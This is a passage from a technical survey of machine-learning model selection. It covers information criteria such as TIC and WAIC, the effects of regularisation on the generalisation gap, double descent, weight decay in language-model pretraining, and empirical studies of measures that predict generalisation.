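where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is correct, C equals H, so CH⁻¹ is the identity matrix. Its trace is the number of parameters, d, and TIC becomes AIC.

The difference matters when a model assumes the wrong noise variance. Suppose we estimate a mean with a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The curvature H is 1 but C is 4, so the gap is 4/n, four times the 1/n that AIC gives for one parameter.

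*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) gives another condition under which C equals H. The model must be calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Its errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output.

### TIC on whole networks

For a neural network, H has one row and one column per weight. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that the exact trace would need about 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small image network. They therefore used approximations. The first replaces H with the Fisher matrix, F, which is the covariance the gradients would have if the model's own probabilities were true. F equals H for common types of network. The approximation that needs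 the least computation then divides the trace of C by the trace of F.

They trained more than 5,000 models with 12 architectures on four image datasets and compared the estimates with the measured gaps. Their theory covers networks near the kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training and it behaves like the linear model of Wei and colleagues. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough sign of this regime. The table gives the rank correlation between the trace ratio and the gap in some of the settings. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

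| Network and data | Weights per training example | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, reduced MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| 2 layers, reduced MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 6 layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The approximation explains only one of the two failures at the top. With the full matrices, the rank correlation rose to 0.53 for the two-layer network but stayed at −0.62 for the three-layer one.

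Naganuma and colleagues got these good results by computing the correction on validation data, so their experiments do not show that training data alone would have been enough. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which are standard in image training, because either can move a network away from the kernel regime. The classical derivation does not cover the networks with the best correlations, because it needs many examples per parameter and they have many parameters per example. The trace ratio ranked the gaps of these networks well, but that does not mean it estimates the size of the gaps accurately.

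In one experiment, Naganuma and colleagues used TIC to stop unpromising training runs early. They trained ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 with many settings, using successive halving in which each round trained the remaining settings for longer. Ranking the partly trained networks by TIC kept the setting that would have finished first, while ranking them by validation loss kept the one that would have finished third. This is a single comparison on one network and one dataset, and the difference could easily come from noise.

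### Counting only the directions that training can use

Shoham and colleagues argue that the trace ratio leaves out a factor, the number of directions in which the loss curves. Earlier work had observed that C is roughly proportional to F in trained classifiers. If C is α times F, then Tr(CF⁻¹) is α times the number of these directions, but the trace ratio is only α. In Shoham and colleagues' experiments, the ratio alone severely underestimated the gap.

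The missing factor has a simple form when training uses weight decay of strength λ. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, that direction contributes h/(h + λ), and the sum over all directions is the soft rank. With λ = 0.1, directions with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01 contribute 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, so three parameters count as about two. The sum of the leverages in a penalised regression has the same form. For a calibrated model with light weight decay, the soft rank divided by n is close to the expected gap. Otherwise,

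expected gap ≈ (Tr(C)/Tr(F)) × soft rank / n.

To test the soft rank, Shoham and colleagues trained three small network designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 5,000 to 20,000 training images and various learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. They shrank the images to 7 by 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrices. They computed several measures from the training data, using F in place of the curvature, and compared them by their Kendall correlation with the gap. This statistic is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

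| Measure from training data | Kendall correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Soft rank, diagonal of F only | 0.68 | 84% |
| Trace of the curvature | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest curvature | 0.08 | 54% |

The trace and the largest curvature, two common measures of how sharp a minimum is, both did far worse. But the comparison was easier than a typical choice among candidates, because the strongest weight decay was ten million times the weakest. A measure that separates those extremes may not separate 20 candidates that a team has already tuned. Ranking the gaps well is also not enough to choose a model, because the team would have to add each candidate's gap to its training loss, which requires the size of the gap.

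Its size depends on the remaining factor, Tr(C)/Tr(F), which can't be estimated reliably from training data. For a classifier, this factor is roughly the squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Shoham and colleagues prove that if an overfitted model gives every correct training label a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half, the ratio on the training data is at most 2ε. This is because, when the correct label has probability q, the squared error is at most 2(1 − q)² and the uncertainty is at least 2q(1 − q), so the ratio is at most (1 − q)/q.

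On new data the ratio is large instead of small, because the model makes some confident mistakes. For example, a two-class model might always give its preferred answer a probability of 99%. If it is right on all its training examples, the ratio on the training data is about 0.01. If it is wrong on 10% of new examples, the ratio on new data is about 10, a thousand times larger. Shoham and colleagues prove the bound for the training data and argue the case for new data informally, but the example shows how large the error can be.

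A ratio near zero on the training data is therefore a sign that the estimate of the gap is unreliable. As expected, the soft rank predicted the gap less well among the more overfitted networks. Shoham and colleagues took the ratio from test data when they estimated the size of the gap accurately. So correcting the training loss of an overfitted network still requires held-out examples, and anyone who has them can measure the test loss directly.

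### Singular models and WAIC

AIC and TIC assume a regular model, in which different parameters give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single best point. Neural networks violate this assumption. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. The weights can also move in some directions without affecting the output. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse and Tr(CH⁻¹) is undefined. Statisticians call such models singular.

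Adding a small constant to the curvature, as weight decay does, makes the curvature matrix invertible again, but it doesn't justify the rest of the derivation, which assumes a unique minimum with a roughly quadratic loss around it. Naganuma and colleagues argue that networks in the kernel regime meet these conditions because they are nearly linear in their weights. Outside that regime, they consider Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) better founded.

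Instead of curvature, WAIC uses many parameter settings drawn from the posterior distribution, which in Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to parameter settings given the data.

1. For each training example, average the probability that the sampled settings give to its actual outcome, and take the negative logarithm. The mean over the examples is the training loss of the averaged model.
2. For each example, compute the variance of the log-probability across the sampled settings.
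3. Add up these variances and divide by n. The result is the estimated gap.

The variance measures how much the log-probability of an example changes across plausible parameter settings. If it hardly changes, the parameters had little freedom to adapt to that example. In a regular, correctly specified model with plenty of data, the variances add up to about the number of parameters, so WAIC agrees with AIC. In a singular model the sum can be much smaller, because moving the parameters in a direction that leaves the predictions unchanged adds no variance.

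Naganuma and colleagues say the sampling takes too much computation to be practical for large networks. They cite Okuno and Yano (2023), who showed that the same variance describes the gap in models with more parameters than examples. Okuno and Yano approximate the variance by adding noise to gradient descent, which needs only gradients and not the curvature matrix that makes TIC so slow to compute.

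## What regularisation does to the gap and to the choice

Regularisation shrinks the average gap by lowering the effective number of parameters, but it also raises the training loss. At the best regularisation strength, a little more would raise the training loss by as much as it lowers the gap.

### A ridge regression with 500 features

Suppose a linear regression has 1,000 examples and 500 features. The features are orthogonal (uncorrelated on the training inputs), and each has a mean square of 1. The noise variance is 1. The signal, which is the mean square of the true averages, is 0.5, and the features capture all of it.

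Ridge regression minimises the training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With these features, the penalty multiplies every least-squares coefficient by the same factor, s = 1/(1 + λ).

Without a penalty, the 500 coefficients absorb half of the noise in the 1,000 outcomes, which leaves an expected training loss of 0.5. The squares of the fitted coefficients add up to 1.0 on average, half from signal and half from absorbed noise. Shrinking the coefficients puts (1 − s)² of that total back into the training loss:

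expected training loss = 0.5 + (1 − s)².

The leverages shrink by the same factor, so the effective number of parameters is 500s. With 500s in place of p, the expected gap 2σ²p/n equals s. Adding this gap to the training loss gives the test loss on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, 1.5 − s + s².

| Multiplier s | Penalty λ | Effective parameters | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
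| 1 | 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

The model with no gap predicts zero for every example, and its test loss is as high as that of the model with no penalty. The best model has neither the lowest training loss nor the smallest gap.

The test loss rises slowly on either side of s = 0.5. Any s from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a loss within 0.01 of the lowest, so using a noisy estimate of the best strength adds little test loss. The best s is the signal divided by the sum of the signal and the absorbed noise, here 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5). If the signal were 4.5, the best s would be 0.9, and the penalty would lower the test loss by only 0.05.

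### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains the name "weight decay" by writing out one gradient descent update of a neural network's weights with a ridge penalty. The penalty multiplies each weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength, and the rest of the update improves the fit. With η = 0.05 and λ = 1, the penalty shrinks every weight by a tenth at each update, though the rest of the update can offset this.

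Early stopping can produce the same shrinkage without a penalty. If the coefficients in the ridge example start at zero, each step closes a fixed fraction, 2η, of their distance to the least-squares solution. After t steps,

s = 1 − (1 − 2η)^t.

With η = 0.05, seven steps give s = 0.52 and 22 steps give s = 0.90. Stopping after seven steps is therefore almost the same as training to the end with λ = 1.

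Dropout sets randomly chosen features (in a network, usually hidden units) to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps each feature with probability q, the added randomness raises the average training loss by (1 − q)/q times the sum of the squared coefficients. This increase is a ridge penalty, and it gives s = q in the example. Dropping each feature with probability 1/2 is equivalent to λ = 1.

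The three methods match this closely only because the features are orthogonal and equally large. In other regressions, each method shrinks some coefficients more than others, in its own pattern. In a neural network the equivalence is only approximate, although weight decay still lowers the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues use to predict the gap. Computing the training loss with dropout on also makes it look too high, so anyone comparing training losses should recompute them with dropout off.

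### Whether regularisation makes training loss a better guide

Training loss ranks two models correctly unless the model with the lower training loss has a generalisation gap that exceeds the other's by more than the difference in their training losses. Regularisation makes every gap smaller, so the gaps should also differ by less, and training loss should rank the models more accurately.

We can test this argument by adding a second model to the ridge example that uses only 100 of the 500 features. These 100 features carry 0.4 of the total signal of 0.5. In the table, both models use the same multiplier.

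| Multiplier s | Training loss, 500 features | Training loss, 100 features | Test loss, 500 features | Test loss, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.125 | 1.250 | 1.225 |
| 0.25 | 1.063 | 1.281 | 1.313 | 1.331 |

The larger model has the lower training loss in every row. Choosing it gives a selection regret of 0.30 without regularisation, 0.025 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 0.25, so the argument that regularisation reduces selection regret is correct. But training loss ranks the models correctly at s = 0.25 only because the penalty is too strong for both. The larger model's test loss there is 1.313, which is worse than at s = 0.5, where it is the wrong choice.

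The argument fails completely when the candidates differ in the strength of regularisation itself. In the ridge example the training loss keeps falling until s = 1, so choosing by training loss always selects the model with no penalty. Training loss works best when the candidates have about the same effective number of parameters, because their gaps are then about equal and cancel, whatever their size. For example, two models with different sets of 500 features, one with a signal of 0.5 and the other 0.45, have the same expected gap at every s.

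Neural networks show both outcomes. Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024), in *Twin*, trained image classifiers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, for 37 pairs of dataset and network design. For each pair, they fitted a curve relating test loss to training loss, L:

test loss = B × L^β + V × L^−v + E.

The first term falls as the training loss falls, the second rises, and E is a floor. With both terms present, the curve is U-shaped. As training loss falls, test loss falls on the right-hand side of the U and rises on the left. The turning point tends to come around when the networks classify almost all their training examples correctly. Some of the 37 pairs covered the whole U and others only one side. The fit was close for most pairs (median R² of 0.955) but poor for some, which lowered the mean to 0.792.

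### Early stopping as a choice among checkpoints

People rarely know in advance how many steps to train for, so they use the validation loss to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. This makes early stopping a selection among candidates as well as a form of regularisation, so the winner's curse applies.

Validation noise does less harm when choosing a stopping step than when choosing among unrelated models. Neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same errors, so most of the noise cancels when they are compared, and their test losses are also close. In the ridge example, stopping anywhere from step 5 to step 9 gives a test loss at most about 0.012 above that of the best step.

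Stopping too soon is a more serious risk, and it probably caused the large shortfalls that Apicella and colleagues found. *Post-Hoc Reversal* describes another way this can happen. Its experiments combined several networks, averaged each network's weights over training, and rescaled the predicted probabilities. After these steps, models from later in training that looked overfitted on their own could outperform earlier ones. Choosing the checkpoint by the combined model's validation score improved both test loss and test error, and the effect was strongest on noisy datasets.

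### The double-descent peak

As a model grows, its test loss can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Opper at least three decades earlier. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit its training data exactly. At 900 coefficients, the earlier regression with 1,000 examples was approaching this peak.

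The Alignment Newsletter explains the peak with a small regression problem. The true relation is y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and there are two training examples. The inputs (−1, 3) have the outcome 3 and the inputs (0, 1) have the outcome 0, so the noise is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. With two coefficients and two examples, only one solution fits the data exactly, including the noise, and its coefficients are −3 and 0 instead of 1 and 1.

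If new inputs are independent with variance 1 and the noise variance is 1, this solution has a test loss of 18. Adding a ridge penalty with weight 1 to the total squared error changes the coefficients to −0.46 and 0.69 and reduces the test loss to 3.2.

A model with more coefficients than examples has many exact solutions. Gradient descent that starts near zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and this limits how much fitting noise harms predictions. The second descent in test error is therefore partly an effect of regularisation without an explicit penalty.

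Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* whether a well-chosen penalty removes the peak. One of their examples is a regression with 500 independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, a noise variance of 0.25, and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1. The table gives the expected test loss for this example.

| Training examples | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
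|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 450 | 2.65 | 0.68 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 550 | 2.80 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, nearly doubling the data from 250 to 490 examples makes the model 14 times worse. With the best penalty, every added example helps, which Nakkiran and colleagues prove for any number of examples and inputs, provided the inputs are of this simple kind. The best penalty on the total squared error is dσ²/‖β‖², where d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squares of the coefficients' true values. At that penalty, the expected test loss is the noise variance plus one term for each direction in the space of inputs. Each term shrinks as the data cover its direction better, and a new example never reduces the coverage of any direction.

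By the same formula, the best penalty strength in the 500-feature example above is dσ²/‖β‖² = 500 × 1/0.5 = 1,000. The squares of each feature also add up to 1,000, so the penalty halves every coefficient.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on settings their proof does not cover. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked as width increased, but with the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily. No single weight decay was best for all widths, so someone who compares model sizes at one fixed setting may reject a size that would do well with stronger weight decay.

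They also found a case in which the expected test loss rises slightly with more data even under the best penalty, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. One input has noiseless outcomes and the other has very noisy ones, so the two coefficients need different penalties, but ridge regression applies the same one to both.

*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) extends the positive result to correlated inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and coefficients grow in proportion. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends it to new data from a different population than the training data. In that case the best penalty can be negative, and most software does not try negative values.

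A peak can also appear as training time increases, mostly when some training labels are wrong. The Alignment Newsletter notes that most published neural-network peaks came from experiments that gave random labels to 10% to 20% of the training examples. Early stopping usually prevents both kinds of peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this as a reason double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

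### Setting the strength without validation data

For ridge regression, the corrections to the training loss are enough to choose s. In the 500-feature example, Mallows' Cp matches the expected test loss at every s, because its derivation makes the same assumptions as the example. GCV gives 2.00, 1.33 and 1.50 at s = 1, 0.5 and 0, and is also lowest at s = 0.5.

Some Bayesian methods for neural networks use the marginal likelihood, a score computed from the training data. Brigato and Mougiakakou note that these methods have not worked well for larger networks and harder tasks. Their own procedure, Twin, chooses a classifier's learning rate and weight decay in four steps.

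1. Train a network on all the data for each pair of learning rate and weight decay on a grid, usually 36 to 100 pairs, with the values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
2. Record each network's training loss, its training accuracy and its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
3. If any network exceeds 99% training accuracy, choose the one with the smallest norm among those that do.
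4. If none does, choose the network with the lowest training loss.

Step 3 is needed because a network that classifies all its training examples correctly can lower its training loss just by enlarging its weights. This makes its predictions more confident without changing which class it predicts, so a lower training loss no longer means a better network. Choosing the smallest norm roughly means choosing the most strongly regularised network that still fits the data.

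Brigato and Mougiakakou rely on a 2019 proof by Lyu and Li about how the margin between a network's scores for correct and wrong answers changes as training continues. But they link the norm to the test loss through the U-shaped curve, which they describe as an assumption based on their experiments.

Twin's choice had a test accuracy on average 1.28 percentage points below that of the best setting in hindsight, over the 37 pairs of dataset and network. The next table compares Twin with choosing by validation data.

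| Datasets | Network | Accuracy, chosen by validation | Accuracy, chosen by Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small datasets | EfficientNet-B0 | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Four small datasets | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| Four small datasets | ResNeXt-101 | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| 11 medical datasets | ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Three photograph datasets | Seven designs | 69.8% | 69.6% |

Twin helped most where data were scarce (30 to 80 images per class) and a validation set would have been small and noisy. On the medical datasets it did about as well as selection on a separate validation set of about 10% of the images.

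The 99% threshold matters more than the grid. The average shortfall from the best setting was 7.8 points with a threshold of 70% and 3.9 with a threshold of 100%, while removing 80% of the grid's cells at random raised the median shortfall only from 1.3 to 1.5 points. Ending unpromising runs early can reduce accuracy when the grid is small. With ResNeXt-101, letting only four of 36 runs finish cut accuracy from 75.6% to 70.4%.

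Twin should be used with caution when labels are noisy. A model can overfit long before it reaches 99% training accuracy. In the ridge regression example, the unpenalised model has a training loss of 0.5, far from a perfect fit, but it has fitted half of the noise. A rule that chose the lowest training loss would pick that model. Twin also tunes only two settings, and Brigato and Mougiakakou tested it only on image classification.

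Most of the later work that Brigato and Mougiakakou cite concerns when to stop a single run. Yuan and colleagues published two such methods in 2025. One decides when to stop training on data with some wrong labels, without using validation data, and the other saves computation by deciding separately for each example when to stop updating on it. Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) decide when to stop from changes in how individual neurons respond. These methods do not provide a score for comparing runs with different settings, so they cannot replace Twin's last two steps.

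When the population changes between validation and deployment, the regularisation strength that does best on validation data may be wrong for deployment. On one such task, Hydrophobic Core, *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) found that the best model in deployment used less dropout and less weight decay than the one selected on validation data, and was four times as wide.

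### Language models that read their data once

A language model that passes through its training text once has little chance to memorise it, so there is little generalisation gap for regularisation to reduce. Developers still use weight decay, commonly with a coefficient of 0.1. The optimiser they use, AdamW, multiplies each weight by one minus the learning rate times the weight decay at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step.

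The evidence on whether weight decay helps is mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, neither kind benefited from weight decay, and both learned faster without it. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) compared two pretraining runs, with and without weight decay. Their validation losses were similar for the first 60,000 steps, and then the run with weight decay did better. The paper's explanation is that large weights limit how much each update can change the model, and weight decay stops them from growing. If so, weight decay would be improving optimisation rather than reducing overfitting.

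Weight decay reduces the generalisation gap. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured the gap in models with a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, by running each finished model on its training text again. The gap fell steadily as weight decay increased. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that, among models that saw the training text once, those with a weight decay of 1.0 had a higher validation loss than those with 0.1 at every compute budget.

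Dropout was common in the 2010s, when researchers trained language models for many passes over small collections of text. In a single pass over a very large collection, dropout mainly slows fitting, and developers of large models usually leave it out.

### Repeated data

The benefit of weight decay is much clearer when a model sees the same text many times. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, removing weight decay badly damaged next-token models trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens but hardly affected the diffusion models. The usual value of 0.1 can be too weak. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that it failed to prevent overfitting in next-token models, and that results kept improving up to 0.5, the highest value tested.

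The best weight decay rises with the number of passes over the data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a 30-million-parameter model needed a weight decay as high as 1.6 at its largest number of passes. The best value can also rise with model size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay together for models trained on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion.

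Tuning weight decay changed which model looked best. At the default weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher validation loss than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each. With weight decay tuned as well, the loss fell steadily with size. A team that kept the default would have concluded that larger models didn't help on so little text. Comparing sizes fairly requires tuning the penalty for each size, as with Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks.

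Lovelace and colleagues measured how much overfitting weight decay prevents. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. They started from the standard formula for how loss falls with model size and data, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, the penalty is

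P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the runs. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. A model could then repeat its data about 3.3 times as often for the same penalty.

Strong weight decay therefore hurts in the first pass but helps more with each repeat. For 250 million tokens, the formula predicts that the benefit outweighs the harm above about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training models with the size and number of passes that the formula gave for each weight decay. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

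| Different tokens | Operations | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two weight decay settings gave similar results near the predicted crossovers (first and third rows), and strong weight decay was clearly better at about three times those budgets. With 250 million tokens and the larger budget, the recommended model had 3 billion parameters and was trained for two passes at the weaker setting, compared with a billion parameters and six passes at the stronger one.

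A developer can use such a formula to choose the weight decay for a large run using many small runs, but fitting it requires a validation loss for each small run. Lovelace and colleagues tested only four strengths, and their formula cannot represent double descent. They also held the other settings fixed when they changed weight decay, so their results do not show whether dropout would allow as many repeats.

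## Predicting the gap of a neural network from its training run

A formula like the one Lovelace and colleagues fitted needs a validation loss from every small run. Researchers have long looked for a number that can be computed from the training run itself and is larger when the gap is larger. TIC and the soft rank are two attempts. Most of the others measure either a property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, or how quickly it learned.

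As with the soft rank, ranking the gaps correctly is enough to choose among candidates only if their training losses are about equal. So it matters whether an experiment compared its measure with the gap, the test loss, or the outcome of an actual choice.

### Norms, margins and sharpness

Many measures used to predict the gap come from generalisation bounds, which are theorems stating that the gap is, with high probability, below some quantity computed from the training data and the network. For large networks, most of these bounds allow error rates above 100%, so they guarantee nothing. But the quantity might still be larger for networks with larger gaps.

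Norms measure the size of the weights. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen its input, and the product of these norms over all layers limits how much the output can change when the input changes. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products.

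The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. In theory, networks with small margins on their training examples should have large gaps.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights move a little. If small changes ruin the fit, training must have tuned the weights precisely to these particular examples. PAC-Bayes bounds formalise this idea for networks with randomly perturbed weights. Worst-case sharpness uses the small change that raises the loss most, instead of a random one.

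Some of these measures can change when the network's predictions do not. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same. If the squared weights in each layer originally added up to 1, the total for the two layers rises from 2 to about 100. The product of spectral norms and the path norm stay the same.

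### The first large comparison

Until 2019, most papers tested a new measure on a handful of networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations of three values for seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser). The rest of the networks came from repeating the experiment and adding a second dataset, SVHN.

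Every run stopped when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. If all runs had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. Nearly all the networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap was almost the same as the test error, and the experiment tested the measures against both.

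Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by its Kendall correlation with the gap over all pairs of networks. They calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would still score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the correlations over the seven settings. That measure scores only 0.11 on this second test.

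| Measure | Correlation over all pairs | Average when one setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
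| True gap plus noise of 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked networks in nearly the reverse of the order its theory implies, probably in part because of dropout. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, but among these networks, those with more dropout tended to have larger norms.

For the best measure, each weight can change by up to a fixed fraction of its own size, and a search finds the most damaging combination of changes. The score is the inverse of the largest fraction at which the training error stays below 10%, so a network that tolerates changes of 20% scores 5, and one that tolerates only 5% scores 20. This measure ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly.

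The last two rows of the table rank the networks by the true gap plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.02, so that the measures can be compared with a validation set. If a network misclassifies 20% of images, 64 held-out images give its error rate a standard error of 0.05, and 400 give 0.02. Over the whole collection, the best measure ranked the networks a little better than about 64 held-out images would. When only one setting changed, it did about as well as 400. A real validation set of either size would rank the networks better than the noisy gaps did, because the networks would share the same images and much of the noise would cancel. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so holding out 400 uses less than 1% of them.

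### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest to find better measures for predicting the gap. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers ran the code on their own collections of networks, of which two were public, two were used for a running leaderboard and four decided the final ranking. Networks of the same design, all with perfect training accuracy, could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

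The scoring aimed to defeat measures like the depth detector.

1. Sort the networks into groups that share the values of one or more settings, such as depth and learning rate.
2. Within each group, take every pair of networks and record which has the larger gap and which has the larger measure.
3. Compute how much the second fact reduces uncertainty about the first, from 0% (no help) to 100% (certainty).
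4. Repeat this for different choices of settings, including none, and keep the lowest result.

Under this rule the depth detector scores zero, because it can't tell networks of equal depth apart. Even measures that order most pairs correctly get low scores. A measure that orders 64% of the pairs in every group correctly scores about 5%, which is roughly what the best measure in the 2019 comparison would have scored. Ordering 75% correctly gives 19%.

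The winning entry, described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), used the network's internal responses to the training images rather than a bound on the weights. One part measured how tightly the responses to images of the same class cluster together, compared with the distance between classes. Another measured how well the network performed on blends of training images, made with a technique called Mixup. Blended images are a little like new data, so this part resembles validation on artificial examples.

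The organisers also provided a baseline made by adding noise to the true gap, and expected few entries to beat it. The contest rewarded correlation with the gap among networks, almost all of which had fitted their training data. It did not test whether these measures would lead to a better choice of model than a small validation set would.

### Looking for the worst case

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory of generalisation is only as good as its weakest prediction. It objected to averaging because an average correlation can hide a setting in which a measure is always wrong.

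One study tested 24 measures for predicting the generalisation gap, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one setting: learning rate, width, depth, the number of training examples or the dataset. The researchers trained each configuration with ten seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by less than the measurement noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons, because widening networks that were already very large barely changed their gaps.

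For every one of the 24 measures, there was at least one comparison in which it pointed the wrong way for all pairs of seeds. The failures depended on the setting:

- Most measures correctly fell when the number of training examples rose. A few norm-based bounds sometimes grew with more data, although the gap shrank, mainly in small, shallow networks.
- Changes in depth defeated many measures in most comparisons. A PAC-Bayes measure that takes the size of the weights into account did well when depth rose from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
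- Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

The last result seems to contradict the 2019 comparison, where several norms failed badly. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs used none, and that such differences can change how a measure varies with the gap.

The worst case is a harsh standard for choosing a model, since a measure that is usually right can still give low average regret. But a team's 20 candidates may differ mainly in one setting, such as depth. If a measure fails on that setting, its average performance over other settings won't help the team choose.

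### Fragile measures and a limit on all bounds

A change to training that hardly affects a network's performance should hardly affect a good measure either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this with ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They increased the number of training images from 100 to 50,000 and tracked the path norm, often regarded as the strongest of the norms.

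With gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With Adam at the same learning rate of 0.01, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000, and it then fell by a factor of 10,000. The test error barely differed between the three versions. Ranking the two Adam networks by path norm would therefore show a millionfold difference between models of about the same quality.

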